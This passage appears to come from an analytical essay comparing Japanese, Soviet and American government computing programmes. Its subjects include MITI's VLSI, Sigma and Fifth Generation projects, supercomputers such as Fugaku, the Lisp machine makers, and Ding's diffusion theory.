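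The project's most plausible contribution was better manufacturing equipment. Fujimura (2009), in *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan*, explains that the size of the patterns on a memory chip then depended almost entirely on the machine that drew them, so engineers could improve that machine without worrying much about the other steps in making a chip. About 50 outside companies, including Canon and Olympus, helped build experimental equipment. Sakakibara reports that foreign suppliers, mostly American, had 70 to 80 per cent of the Japanese market for chip-making equipment when the project began and about 50 per cent in 1980.

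The head of Texas Instruments dismissed the budget, saying his company could afford to spend that much on its own and did. But for the five Japanese firms, it was two or three times what they might otherwise have spent on chip research each year. Callon's *Divided Sun* (1995), a critical history of MITI's high-technology projects, counts even this one as only a partial success. He argues, as summarised in MIT Technology Review's *Questioning Japan's Miracle* (1997), that the firms cooperated because they were short of money and afraid of IBM. That seems right, and it suggests the project was well timed. The project probably gave the companies good equipment a few years early, which they then turned into sales through their own heavy investment.

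When the Japanese chip industry slumped in the 1990s, officials and companies tried the same method again. Fujimura describes a dozen new research consortia. The first phase of one of them, ASET, led to 246 patent applications, but hardly anyone valued the results, partly because equipment makers had not been directly involved. Two others, MIRAI and Selete, shared a building, yet their researchers learned of each other's work only at open seminars and scientific meetings, and ended up doing nearly the same research on a new insulating material. Fujimura argues that dividing the work between separate organisations no longer made sense because chips had become much more complicated, and the choice of material and the design of the transistor now depended on each other.

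Japan's memory chips caused a much longer reaction abroad than the Fifth Generation did. In 1986 the United States made Japan accept minimum prices for the chips, and in 1987 it imposed 100 per cent tariffs on some Japanese goods because it thought Japan was breaking the agreement. Sematech, the chip makers' consortium partly funded by DARPA, was part of the same reaction. South Korean companies may have gained the most from the price agreement. Negrine and colleagues argue that it allowed them to undercut Japanese companies, whose market share later collapsed.

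### Sigma and the problem of software

If MITI did well with chips because it was catching up, it should also have done well with software. In 1985 it began the Sigma project, with about 25 billion yen from government and industry over five years. Cusumano describes a deliberately unambitious plan to give programmers across Japan, especially at small firms, compatible workstations, about 30 standard programming tools and a network for exchanging pieces of software. The system was based on Unix, an operating system AT&T had developed in the United States around 1970. The project involved 189 companies in some way, and the planners expected about 10,000 sites to use the system.

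In 1989, a few months before Sigma's commercial launch, Cusumano expected it to do some good because it promised little that was new. But he also saw weaknesses. A small group of officials, managers and professors had designed it without enough advice from experienced Unix users. About a dozen manufacturers were writing their own versions of the operating system, and most disliked the common specifications and kept trying to improve them. Several of the best Japanese programming tools ran only on large computers that were incompatible with Unix, so Sigma didn't help people who wanted those tools. Customers were also free to buy cheaper computers instead of Sigma workstations.

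These weaknesses mattered more than the modest goal. A private company took over the system in 1990, as planned, but few programmers adopted it, and ordinary Unix workstations from American firms such as Sun became the usual choice. People in the Japanese software industry generally remember Sigma as a failure.

MITI had made similar mistakes before. From 1970 to 1978, one of its agencies spent 10 billion yen acquiring 70 ready-made programs, although Japanese customers strongly preferred custom software and often expected the computer maker to supply it free. From 1973, the ministry gave another 3 billion yen to 40 software houses to write standard program parts, which hardly any customers wanted. Neither project required a scientific breakthrough. A programming tool is only good if programmers find it useful, and MITI's committees were poorly placed to judge this. Progress in chipmaking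 was easier to assess because engineers can measure the width of a line on a chip without asking customers.

### When MITI asked rivals to share

MITI's separate supercomputer project aimed for 10 gigaflops, or 10 billion arithmetic operations a second, by the end of the decade, a clearer goal than the Fifth Generation's. The conference paper *Overview of scientific computing system* gives its budget as 23 billion yen, about 100 million dollars. *Cold numbers* (De Liso, Filatrella and colleagues, 2019) gives nearly 135 million dollars. The fall of the dollar during the 1980s could explain the difference.

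The project reached its target. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of Project on High-Speed Calculation for Science and Engineering (Supercomputer Project)* reports that PHI, a system with four processors, exceeded 10 gigaflops. But the manufacturers working on the project were also developing their own supercomputers, which were ahead. Fujitsu and Hitachi announced their first commercial supercomputers in the summer of 1982, months after the project started, and NEC followed in April 1983. In April 1989, while MITI's project was still finishing, NEC announced a commercial series with a maximum speed of 22 gigaflops, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum.

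Callon reports that when engineers from NEC and Hitachi came to work at a Fujitsu research site, Fujitsu would not let them ride the bus from the railway station, in case they overheard trade secrets. At the site, they had to stay in their own rooms except to go to the toilet. The joint design required Fujitsu to give its rivals detailed information about a product it was already selling, and Fujitsu eventually refused. In the chip project, the same companies had shared methods for making chips but not information about their products. By the 1980s they were also richer, and each saw the others, more than IBM, as its main competitors.

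MITI had better reasons to pay for the project's work on new materials. *The High-Speed Computing System for Scientific and Technological Uses Project* (Fransman, 2009) explains that this work was too uncertain for companies to fund adequately on their own. One material was gallium arsenide, which can switch faster than silicon. The project also worked on Josephson junctions, superconducting switches that operate near absolute zero. In 1983, IBM ended its own attempt to build a Josephson computer after spending about $300 million. The Japanese continued until 1990 and made a working processor with 24,000 junctions. An American panel later praised the results highly, but no manufacturer used the junctions in a commercial supercomputer because ordinary silicon kept improving. Gallium arsenide did somewhat better, and Fujitsu used gallium arsenide chips in a supercomputer it announced in 1992.

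Americans worried about the supercomputers that the companies sold. The Los Angeles Times (1987) counted 148 machines by the American leader, Cray, installed by the end of 1986, and 55 by the three Japanese makers together. Physics Today reports that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was ready to lease an NEC supercomputer in 1987, but the Commerce Department pressed the university to cancel because it suspected NEC of selling below cost. Clemmitt describes in *Livermore's Purchase Of Japanese Supercomputer Is Blocked* how opposition in Congress later stopped a plan to let an American weapons laboratory buy one. Again, the pressure came from products and had little to do with MITI's research project.

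Callon also offers an explanation for why the Fifth Generation project kept its special machines. When cheap Unix workstations appeared in the mid-1980s, the companies wanted to move the research onto them. MITI's officials preferred the original plan, partly because taxpayers and the Ministry of Finance wanted to see "something in metal" for their money, and a special computer is easier to show to a budget official than software on an ordinary workstation. A futuristic project was also less likely to annoy the United States. If Callon is right, the finance ministry and foreign trade officials influenced the design more than any future user did. But the researchers' belief in logic programming would also have favoured the special machines, so his explanation may be incomplete.

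MITI followed the Fifth Generation with Real World Computing, which ran from 1992 to 2001 with a planned budget of the same order. Research institutes in Europe and Singapore joined, and nobody abroad seems to have been alarmed. MITI now backed neural networks, which would later transform artificial intelligence, but it did so about 20 years before there were enough data and fast enough chips to make them work well. The project's most widely used result was probably software for combining ordinary personal computers into one parallel machine, a fairly small part of the original plan.

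### Supercomputers with users waiting

Japan's National Aerospace Laboratory needed a supercomputer to simulate airflow around aircraft. It developed the Numerical Wind Tunnel with Fujitsu under Hajime Miyoshi, one of the laboratory's senior managers, and began using it in January 1993. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Numerical Wind Tunnel* notes that the machine led the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest computers, from 1993 to 1995 and stayed in use for nine years. Because the laboratory would use the machine it helped design, it had good reason to make sure its own programs ran well on it.

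Miyoshi then led the development of the Earth Simulator, which NEC built for research on the climate and earthquakes. It began operating in 2002 and cost about 500 million dollars, including the building that housed it. On the TOP500's test, which measures how quickly a computer solves a large set of equations, it was almost five times as fast as the American machine it replaced at the top of the list.

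Japan's Earth Simulator shocked many American researchers. Reed, Gannon and Dongarra (2022), in *Reinventing High Performance Computing*, recall substantial concern that the United States had lost its lead. They explain that the ranking was misleading because the United States was spending more than Japan on supercomputers for its nuclear weapons laboratories, but had divided the money among several machines over several years. Those machines mostly used ordinary commercial processors, while NEC had designed special ones for scientific calculation. Scientists from other countries could use the Earth Simulator, whereas the American weapons computers served only domestic purposes.

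The Earth Simulator had some effect on American policy. Congress held hearings and in 2004 passed a law requiring the Department of Energy to provide leading computers for civilian science. This is better evidence of race pressure than most of what followed the Fifth Generation announcement. But IBM's Blue Gene/L, which took first place from Japan in November 2004, had been in development since before the Earth Simulator was switched on. Japan then took more than six years to regain first place, with the K computer in June 2011.

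Domestic politics nearly ended the K supercomputer project. In November 2009, a government panel looking for savings questioned the project, which had already cost 54.5 billion yen and was likely to need another 70 billion. "Does Japan need to be No.1 in this?" one member asked, according to International Business Times' *Japan's freeze on supercomputers marks end of era*. NEC and Hitachi had already pulled out, leaving Fujitsu as the only manufacturer. The government restored most of the money after loud protests from scientists. Still, the panel member had asked a good question, because the ranking impressed the public but climate researchers needed a fast machine whether or not it ranked first.

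The team behind K's successor, Fugaku, seems to have understood this. The science ministry started the project in 2014, and it cost about 130 billion yen. In *Looking Back on Supercomputer Fugaku Development Project* (2020), project leader Yutaka Ishikawa explains that the aim was to run some real scientific programs 100 times faster than K while using no more than 40 megawatts. The planners had also wanted a theoretical speed of about 1 exaflop, or a billion billion operations a second. One design was expected to reach that speed on the standard ranking test, but they rejected it because it would have suited too few scientific programs. Nine groups working on applications and 13 working on hardware and system software then designed the machine together, and at first several of them met every day.

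In 2016 the engineers found that the planned chip technology would not be good enough, and they chose to wait one to two years for the next technology rather than lower the target. Ishikawa also asked Fujitsu for a faster, less precise kind of arithmetic that is useful in artificial intelligence. Fujitsu refused at first, fearing more delays, but later agreed. In June 2020 Fugaku came first on four tests, including the one the planners had declined to design for. Ishikawa's account of his own project is naturally favourable, but giving up the more impressive figure shows that the scientists' needs came first.

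These machines did the jobs Japan built them for, but they did not bring its computer makers a large export business. Reed and colleagues report that by the early 2020s, 96 per cent of the systems on the TOP500 list ran on processors from the American companies Intel and AMD.

### The Soviet copy of System/360

In the late 1960s, Japan and the Soviet Union both set their sights on IBM's System/360, a family of computers of different sizes, introduced in 1964, that could all run the same programs. In December 1966, MITI started a five-year project with 10 billion yen to build a computer that would outperform System/360, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Launch of the large ultra-high-performance computer development project* (2023). Soviet officials decided, in stages between 1967 and 1969, to copy System/360.

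The Soviet Union had good reasons to copy IBM's design. Its factories made many kinds of computer that could not run one another's programs, and all of them had little software. A compatible copy would run IBM's large stock of software, which the country could use without paying. Sergei Lebedev, who had designed the BESM-6, the best Soviet computer of the time, opposed the decision. He and others feared that copying a design already several years old would keep the country behind and waste the skills of its own engineers. Some officials would have preferred a partnership with the British company ICL.

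The Soviet Union and five of its allies went ahead with a programme they called the Unified System. The first models appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already replacing System/360 with System/370. The countries went on copying newer IBM designs for about two decades and made thousands of computers. Spending in roubles at official prices cannot be usefully compared with spending in dollars or yen, but the programme was clearly much larger than any single MITI project. It kept its funding and its users but stayed years behind IBM.

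Copying alone cannot explain that, since Fujitsu and Hitachi also made their computers compatible with IBM's and became strong competitors. The difference may be that Japan's manufacturers refused MITI's 1960 proposal to put all of the country's computer production into one state-sponsored company, which Shimamoto (2021) describes in *Unintended consequences of industrial policy*. MITI settled for helping with research and setting up a joint company, JECC, to rent out the manufacturers' computers. JECC paid the manufacturer at once, which helped firms with little cash. But when a customer returned a computer, the manufacturer had to buy it back at its remaining book value, so a firm that made poor machines still lost money.

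Soviet planners allocated computers to users, who could rarely choose another maker. A factory did well if it delivered the planned number, so it had little to gain from better software or repairs. Central control sustained the effort to match IBM for far longer than Japanese or American politics would probably have allowed, but it also removed most of the information about whether the computers were any good.

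Western restrictions on the sale of advanced computers and chip-making equipment also held the Soviet Union back, while the Japanese VLSI project was free to spend a quarter to a third of its budget on American equipment. With the same planners but open access to Western suppliers, the Soviet Union would probably have been less far behind. It had good scientists. De Liso and colleagues describe how groups in Moscow used superconductors to make the world's fastest circuit in 1986, working partly with a laboratory that the government had set up to take apart and copy foreign chips. But Soviet industry was poor at turning such results into products.

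The Soviet Union also responded to Japan's Fifth Generation project, setting up a temporary research group called START in Novosibirsk in 1985 with three years to work on a new generation of computers. The group built a workstation called Kronos and prototypes of a parallel computer, then disbanded on schedule in 1988. Soviet factories never mass-produced its machines. START was small compared with the Unified System, so the Japanese announcement seems to have given Soviet researchers an opportunity more than it worried their leaders.

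### Three explanations

The results might depend on whether a programme's goal was to catch up or to advance the frontier, whether it had real users from the start, or how much the participating firms competed.

| Programme | Goal | Committed users at the start | Rival makers | Use of the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSI | catch-up | the chip makers themselves | yes | wide |
| Sigma | catch-up | few | yes | little |
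| MITI's supercomputer project | frontier | none | yes | some of the materials |
| Fifth Generation | frontier | none | yes | little |
| Real World Computing | frontier | none | yes | some of the software |
| Earth Simulator, K and Fugaku | faster versions of known designs | scientists | few or none | wide, in science |
| Soviet Unified System | catch-up | many, without a choice | few | wide, within the Soviet bloc |

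The difference between catch-up and frontier goals explains the contrast between the chip project and the Fifth Generation, and it also fits the Josephson computer. It fits MITI's better record in areas such as consumer electronics, where little new ground had to be broken, a record that MIT Technology Review criticised Callon for ignoring. But Sigma, the software packages and, outside computing, the YS-11 passenger aircraft of the 1960s all failed although their technology already existed. According to Shimamoto, a state-backed company designed and sold the YS-11, and manufacturers built parts to its drawings for their costs plus a profit. The manufacturers had no reason to find out what airlines wanted, and the company lost 14.5 billion yen in fiscal 1970 alone.

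A catch-up goal is also easier to recognise afterwards. Sakakibara reports that many engineers in 1976 thought VLSI chips faced serious technical obstacles and that much of the equipment would have to be new. If the project had failed, historians might well have called it a frontier project.

The presence or absence of committed users is a better explanation. It accounts for the success of the scientific supercomputers and the failure of Sigma and the YS-11, and it helps to explain the VLSI project, in which the companies that did the research were also going to use the results. But committed users do not guarantee success. Strategic Computing had the American armed services as customers, yet its assistant for fighter pilots never entered service. The Soviet case suggests that users help less when they cannot go elsewhere, because the manufacturer loses nothing by ignoring their complaints.

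The effect of rivalry depends on what the firms have to share. Competition in selling computers kept Japanese manufacturers efficient, and the Soviet Union suffered from having so little of it. Within joint projects, rivalry did little harm when the firms shared only equipment and methods, but it crippled projects in which MITI wanted them to design a product together. The Fugaku project managed with a single manufacturer, perhaps because demanding scientists supplied some of the pressure that would otherwise have come from competitors.

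These explanations don't fit the chip consortia of the 1990s. The consortia were partly trying to catch up, their members were going to use the results, and the companies shared much the same kind of research as in the 1970s, but the results still disappointed nearly everyone. The best explanation is probably Fujimura's point about the growing complexity of chips, which concerns the technology itself. Real World Computing also fits the explanations poorly, because it produced software that people wanted even though it was a frontier project without committed users.

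Seven cases are too few to prove a rule. Three yes-or-no explanations give eight possible combinations, more than the table has rows, so anyone looking for a pattern is almost certain to find one. The cases are also not independent, since MITI ran five of them with many of the same companies. The table covers famous programmes and leaves out those that quietly did a little good or a little harm. Whether a programme counts as a success also depends on who is judging. K was a success for the scientists who used it, but it would look like a failure to anyone who expected it to revive Japan's computer exports.

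## Comparison with the commercial computer industry in the United States

IBM began selling its personal computer in August 1981, two months before the Tokyo conference. It bought the main parts from other companies, including a processor from Intel and an operating system from Microsoft. Competitors could buy the same parts, and they soon built cheaper computers that ran the same programs. Over the next dozen years American companies sold millions of personal computers. They also led the markets for workstations, which were more powerful desktop computers for engineers and scientists, and for packaged software. Packaged software, such as spreadsheets and databases, is written once and sold to thousands of customers. These products had little to do with artificial intelligence, and no government had drawn up a timetable for them.

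### Speed, prices and market shares

The standard processors in these computers improved very quickly. In the newsletter *Microprocessor Report* in January 1995, Gwennap estimated that a 100-megahertz Pentium was about 200 times as fast as the 8088 of 1979, the first chip in the Intel x86 family used in personal computers. Speeds in that family had risen by about 40 per cent a year in the 1980s and 50 per cent a year after that. Many workstations used RISC chips, which have simpler instructions and carry them out faster. The best of these improved by about 55 per cent a year, or 50-fold in nine years. The figures are approximate because Gwennap had to combine several speed tests, none of which covered the whole period.

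Prices fell at the same time. Intel's 486 processor cost about $1,000 in 1989 and less than $500 by 1991.

Speed alone did not decide which chips people bought. The RISC chips that competed for ordinary desktop computers were about 40 per cent faster than Intel's, but Gwennap thought this was too little to make up for the x86 family's advantage in software. A fast computer with hardly any software, such as ICOT's, would have had even more trouble competing.

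By the late 1980s, Japanese firms made most of the world's memory chips, while American firms dominated microprocessors, workstations and packaged software. Japanese firms overtook American firms in the overall chip market in the mid-1980s, but American firms regained the lead in about 1993.

The United States also led in artificial intelligence. The US Department of Commerce's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* estimates the world market at about $900 million in 1993 and the American share at over 60 per cent. These figures include systems that companies and government agencies developed for their own use. Specialist vendors in North America sold only a little over $200 million worth. Intel's sales that year were nearly $9 billion, about ten times the world market for artificial intelligence.

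### How standard chips overtook special ones

That difference in size is central to an argument Stickel made in his 1992 evaluation of ICOT, where he blamed its machines' lack of commercial appeal on their special processors. His argument has four steps:

1. A company has to pay for the design of a processor before it sells a single one.
2. The maker of a specialised processor has few customers, so each of them has to cover a large share of that cost. The processor is often too expensive to compete.
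3. The maker of a mass-market processor has many customers, and can use their money to develop a faster version.
4. The faster version speeds up everything, including work that the chip does not suit particularly well. Eventually it competes with the specialised processor even at the specialised processor's own task.

Stickel gave no figures, but Gwennap's growth rates can be used to work out an example. Suppose a special logic machine is five times as fast as a standard computer at the same price, and standard computers improve by 50 per cent a year. Standard computers would be 3.4 times as fast as they were at the start after three years and 5.1 times as fast after four. The special machine would therefore lose its advantage in about four years, the length of the middle stage of the Japanese plan. If engineers needed that long to develop it, it would be no faster than an ordinary computer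 by the time they finished.

This example assumes that nobody improves the special machine. In practice, its engineers can redesign it and benefit from the same advances in chipmaking as everyone else. The table shows how long an advantage lasts if standard computers improve by 50 per cent a year.

| Initial advantage | Special machine never improves | Special machine improves 25 per cent a year |
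|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 years | 3.8 years |
| 5 times | 4.0 years | 8.8 years |
| 10 times | 5.7 years | 12.6 years |

Stickel's argument depends on the mass-market chip improving faster than the special machine, which would otherwise keep its advantage. ICOT's processors did improve more slowly. They went from 30,000 LIPS at the end of 1983 to between 200,000 and 600,000 in 1992, or 25 to 42 per cent a year, while RISC chips were improving by 55 per cent a year. By 1994 an ordinary workstation ran ICOT's language faster than one of its special processors did.

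A government can pay for improvements that a small market cannot, but only if it spends on the same scale as the mass market, year after year. MITI's spending on the project, including software, peaked at about 55 million dollars a year. Intel's research and development budget was more than ten times that.

Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, calculated how many copies a specialised processor must sell to break even. If ordinary processors improved by 48 per cent a year, as they did when progress was fastest, a specialised processor that was 100 times as fast had to sell about 83,000 copies, and one that was twice as fast had to sell about a million. ICOT's five parallel machines had room for 1,056 processors altogether, about one-eightieth of the lower figure. Chips were much cheaper to design in the 1980s than they are now, so the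 break-even numbers for ICOT would have been lower, but probably not 80 times lower.

Specialised chips needed fewer copies to be worthwhile once ordinary processors began improving more slowly. At 8 per cent a year, the rate from 2008 to 2013, the same calculation gives about 15,000 copies for the very fast processor and 81,000 for the one that is twice as fast. Specialised chips became worthwhile for many more purposes, including training large neural networks (deep learning). The most successful of them, graphics processors, already had a large market in computer games. ICOT had chosen special hardware when the rapid improvement of ordinary processors made it particularly hard to justify, and it had no other group of customers to share the cost.

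Stickel thought ICOT had good reason to use its own machines, since no other available computer suited its research as well. But he wanted ICOT to move the software to ordinary computers once the research was done, which is more or less what happened.

### The Lisp machine makers

American companies made a similar bet with private money. Programs in the language Lisp needed a lot of memory and ran slowly on ordinary computers. The PDP-10, which many users shared in the 1970s, could address only about 262,000 memory locations, too few for a large expert system. Tom Knight, a researcher at MIT, helped develop a computer specially for Lisp. *Symbolics, Inc*, by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, reports that a short program for multiplying a series of numbers took up 576 bits on the PDP-10 and 160 on Knight's machine. The Lisp machine also served one person at a time, who could stop a program,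 correct it and let it continue.

In 1980 a group of 21 people, mostly from MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, founded Symbolics to sell computers designed to run the Lisp programming language. The company grew quickly, and in fiscal 1986 it sold $101.6 million worth of products. Product sales then fell to $82.1 million in 1987 and $55.6 million in 1988, a drop of 45 per cent in two years. Income from training and consulting doubled over the same period, but only to $25.5 million. Symbolics filed for bankruptcy a few years later.

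Symbolics's competitors did no better. Lisp Machines Inc., which came out of the same laboratory as Symbolics, failed in 1987, and Texas Instruments and Xerox gave up making Lisp machines. In *The Lisp Machine*, Withington (1991) defended such machines on behalf of Symbolics but acknowledged that many makers had gone out of business, that customers were moving towards standard computers, and that RISC chips had improved. Programmers had also found ways to make Lisp run well on ordinary workstations. Lisp was still better on a Lisp machine, but few customers thought the difference was worth the price.

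Symbolics was badly managed, which is another possible explanation. Graylin and colleagues report that the board interviewed more than 40 people for the job of chief executive and hired none of them. Staff disagreed about whether the company sold workstations, software or artificial intelligence. Although fairly small, it designed almost everything itself, from the chips to the email program. The chairman and the chief operating officer fought over whether to imitate Sun's broad marketing, and in January 1988 the board forced both out.

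Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, studied a wider group of companies and interviewed more than 20 people connected with them. She found inexperienced managers at many of the firms, and products that did not work with their customers' existing computers. She also blamed the high cost of special hardware and the firms' failure to notice that business was moving to personal computers. Poor management may explain why Symbolics handled the crisis so badly, but it less convincingly explains why a whole group of companies, including divisions of two large and experienced corporations, failed within a few years.

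Symbolics also depended partly on government money, because DARPA paid for many expert-system projects that used its machines. Cuts in military research on artificial intelligence, which began in 1986, are a more likely cause of part of the fall in sales than the end of Reagan's missile defence programme. Graylin and colleagues link the fall to that programme's end, but it continued into the 1990s. Because of the government funding, the Lisp machines are a weaker test of private judgment than they would have been with purely commercial customers.

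Even so, Symbolics learned of the mistake from its customers, who stopped buying Lisp machines within about two years of the first good alternatives, and the company had to react. ICOT had no customers to lose, and MITI raised the project's average budget in 1989, the year after Symbolics reported its second large fall in sales. The market ended a bad investment sooner, but it also ended much of the research at Symbolics, which might have been useful to others.

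### Public money behind commercial products

The rest of the American computer industry also owed a good deal to the government. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that federal agencies had provided about 70 per cent of the money for university research in computer science since 1973. Before 1960, according to the same history, government money accounted for roughly three-quarters of the whole computer field. Federal contracts paid for more than half of IBM's research and development in the 1950s and about 35 per cent in 1963.

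Both public and private money paid for the development of RISC chips in the United States. John Cocke invented the approach at IBM, but the company did not use it widely because it might have hurt sales of existing products. DARPA then funded further research by David Patterson at the University of California, Berkeley, and John Hennessy at Stanford. Sun, which had grown out of DARPA-sponsored research at Stanford, and a new company called MIPS turned their designs into products. When ICOT's language ran faster on a Sun workstation than on ICOT's own machines, the faster machine was therefore also based on government-funded research, though commercial companies had done most of the work of turning that research into a product.

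The Internet started as a more direct public project. DARPA wanted its researchers to be able to use one another's computers, and hired a small company, Bolt, Beranek and Newman, to connect them. The telephone company AT&T did not take part. The National Science Foundation later paid for a larger university network that grew into the Internet. Email was not part of DARPA's original plan, and few people expected it to become so popular.

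Personal computers owed much less to the government. Xerox and Apple did most of the early work, and IBM then developed its own version. But the federal government had funded some of the ideas these companies used, including the mouse.

The American personal computer, workstation and packaged software industries were commercially driven, in that companies decided what to build by what they expected to sell. American artificial intelligence was much less so. The Commerce Department estimates that the federal government funded 75 per cent of the country's AI research between 1989 and 1994, at about $150 million a year. That was nearly three times what MITI spent on the Fifth Generation project in the year of its highest spending, though Japan also had other research programmes. Commercial AI vendors mostly lost money, and four of the larger ones lost a combined $106 million on revenue of $473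 million from 1988 to 1993.

The armed forces were the largest users of artificial intelligence in the world. The department repeats a report that a program that planned the movement of troops and supplies to Saudi Arabia before the Gulf War of 1991 had saved more than DARPA had spent on artificial intelligence in 30 years. Even if this is exaggerated, the program, unlike ICOT's applications, had a customer that urgently needed it.

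Neither country is a good example of commercially driven artificial intelligence in these years. The American products that overtook ICOT's machines were ordinary computers, and their makers were mostly working on problems other than artificial intelligence.

### Many funders or one plan

American government support also differed from Japan's project in that it came from several agencies. DARPA gave large sums to a few universities, while the National Science Foundation gave smaller grants to many researchers. The space, energy and health agencies paid for work related to their own tasks. A researcher whom one agency turned down could try another.

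In the 1970s, Michael Stonebraker of Berkeley had to ask several government agencies for money to build a relational database, which stores information in tables and lets users ask questions without knowing how the computer has arranged it. Edgar Codd had developed the idea at IBM, which saw it as a threat to its existing database products. DARPA and the Office of Naval Research refused to support Stonebraker because the Pentagon was already paying for other database research. The National Science Foundation, an air force research office and another part of the navy agreed to fund him. Stonebraker's team gave away the source code of its system, Ingres, and he founded a company to sell a commercial version. Relational databases became a business worth billions of dollars. A single national committee might well have refused him as DARPA did, which would have ended the proposal.

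If each approach has a 20 per cent chance of working, a country that funds five independent approaches has a 67 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, compared with 20 per cent if it funds only one. ICOT's plan was closer to funding a single approach because the language, the machines and most of the applications depended on logic programming.

The calculation assumes that a fifth of the money is enough for each approach. That may be true of university software projects, but it is often false for projects that need expensive equipment, and MITI's chip project of the 1970s probably benefited from concentrating its money. Spreading money also leads to more duplication and failures. *Funding a Revolution* relies on selected cases, most of them successes, so it is better at showing how useful research came about than how much federal spending was wasted.

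American officials were not especially good at picking winners either. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme largely ignored research on networks, according to Times Higher Education's *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* (2004), even though Robert Kahn, who proposed the programme, had helped to design the Internet's basic rules. The omission did little harm because other agencies were funding networks. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, also find that Washington repeatedly misjudged which technologies were strategic during its rivalry with Japan. From 1989 to 1992 the Pentagon published an annual list of 20 technologies it considered critical. Ding and Dafoe argue that a technology deserves attention from the top of government only if it is important, companies or military services would neglect it on their own, and its benefits would stay mostly within the country.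 Many important technologies fail one of the other two conditions.

### Ding's argument about diffusion

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, offers a broader explanation of why Japan did not overtake the United States. He argues that economic leadership depends more on how widely a country uses general-purpose technologies than on how strong its new industries are. Many people in the 1980s had assumed that the new industries would be decisive. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, are useful in most industries, but companies need decades to learn to use them well. Companies also need large numbers of competent engineers, so a country gains more from training them than from having a few brilliant inventors.

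Japan is an important case for this theory because the two views predict different results. Japanese companies led in consumer electronics and several other new industries, so on the older view Japan should have taken over economic leadership. Ding argues that the United States kept its lead because its companies adopted computers more quickly and in more parts of the economy. Japanese service industries in particular gained little from computers, while American productivity grew rapidly in the 1990s. He supports this with a statistical comparison of software engineering training and the spread of computers across a larger group of countries.

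According to the National Research Council, the United States had six university departments of computer science and computer engineering in 1965 and 148 in 1995. The number of graduate students in computer science rose from 257 in 1966 to 11,500 in 1995. Federal research contracts paid for many of these students. This was also state support, but it let students and their future employers decide how to use the skills. ICOT also trained people very well, but it trained only a few hundred, and partly in a programming language that hardly any company used.

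The spread of expert systems fits Ding's account less well. Feigenbaum's panel found that Japanese companies had largely caught up with American ones in this field by 1992. They could therefore adopt new software quickly when their suppliers helped them. Ding's argument depends on more ordinary uses of computers, which mattered far more to the economy.

In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Daniel Drezner argues that Ding's theory explains the past better than it guides decisions, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. He also thinks it leaves out politics, since every policy for spreading a technology has winners and losers. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want Ding to specify which kinds of schools and training work, instead of inferring it afterwards from where the technology spread. This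 is a serious problem for anyone using the theory as advice. MITI's Sigma project, for example, failed even though it offered programming tools to small companies, which sounds like the kind of policy Ding would favour.

David Kang doubts that Japan needs such an elaborate explanation. He thinks it was never likely to catch up because it had only about a third of America's population, so its people would have had to produce three times as much each. Kang overstates the difference. The United States had about 250 million people in 1990, not 350 million, and Japan had about half as many. Ding replies that he is interested in productivity as well as size. In the early 1990s, Japan's output per person reached about 85 per cent of the American level and its whole economy about 71 per cent. Those figures make the challenge look real, but Kang's main point still holds, because Japan would have needed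 about twice America's output per person to have the larger economy.

Kang also blames political complacency, arguing that Japan's economy grew by less than 1 per cent a year from 1990 to 2019 because the country was unwilling to make necessary reforms. His explanation competes with Ding's, but both could be partly right, because a company that faces little pressure to change has less reason to reorganise its work around computers.

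### Other differences between the two countries

Several differences between the two industries were unrelated to how either government paid for research. Early personal computers could not easily display Japanese characters. NEC solved this with special hardware and took more than half of the Japanese market, but its computers were incompatible with IBM's. Japanese users therefore paid more and had less choice of software until about 1990, when IBM's Japanese subsidiary released a version of the standard operating system that displayed the characters without special hardware.

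Language also affected the market for software. An American company could write a program in English for a large home market and then sell it with few changes in many other countries. A Japanese program had few customers abroad without translation, and large Japanese companies preferred custom software. Japanese software firms therefore sold fewer copies and had less money for the next version. Stickel's argument about processors applies here too, and American software companies would have had this advantage even if MITI had never supported a software project.

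Trade policy and exchange rates complicate the comparison of market shares. Minimum prices for Japanese memory chips, American resistance to Japanese supercomputers, and the fall of the dollar all affected sales. A computer that cost a million yen to make cost about $4,200 at the exchange rate of the early 1980s and about $7,700 at the 1992 rate. Japanese exporters had to raise their dollar prices or accept lower profits, however good their products were.

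The financial crash is the largest complication for the 1990s. Japanese share prices peaked at the end of 1989 and lost more than half their value by the summer of 1992. Land prices also fell, and banks were left with large bad debts. Japanese companies may have bought fewer computers during the slump because they were short of money, in which case the slow spread of computing was partly a result of Japan's economic problems and not their cause. The crash is a poor explanation for what went wrong at ICOT itself, because MITI's spending on the project peaked in fiscal 1991 and most of the important technical choices dated from the mid-1980s. But it probably made Japanese computer companies less willing to spend money turning ICOT's results into products.

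## Statistical studies of research consortia and industrial targeting

Japan and the United States differed in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of government support. With data on hundreds of firms, economists can compare firms that received support with similar firms in the same country that did not. They have done this for Japan's research consortia and for Sematech, the consortium that American chip makers formed in 1987, and have made similar comparisons between whole industries. These studies mostly find small benefits from consortia and no clear benefit from Japan's aid to industries, but newer work on South Korea is more favourable to such aid.

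### Selection bias

Governments choose which industries to support, so comparing them with other industries can make a policy look much better or worse than it is. Suppose a subsidy adds 1 percentage point to an industry's annual growth, and a government gives it to industries that would otherwise shrink by 2 per cent a year. They now shrink by 1 per cent. If industries without the subsidy grow by 3 per cent, a simple comparison suggests that the subsidy lowered annual growth by 4 points instead of raising it by 1.

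Research consortia usually have the opposite problem and can look more effective than they are. Mariko Sakakibara explains in *Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan* that governments try to attract firms with strong research programmes to get the best return on their money. (She is not the Sakakibara who studied MITI's chip project in 1983.) If a member firm would have filed 120 patents anyway, comparing it with a non-member that files 100 makes the consortium look successful even if it had no effect.

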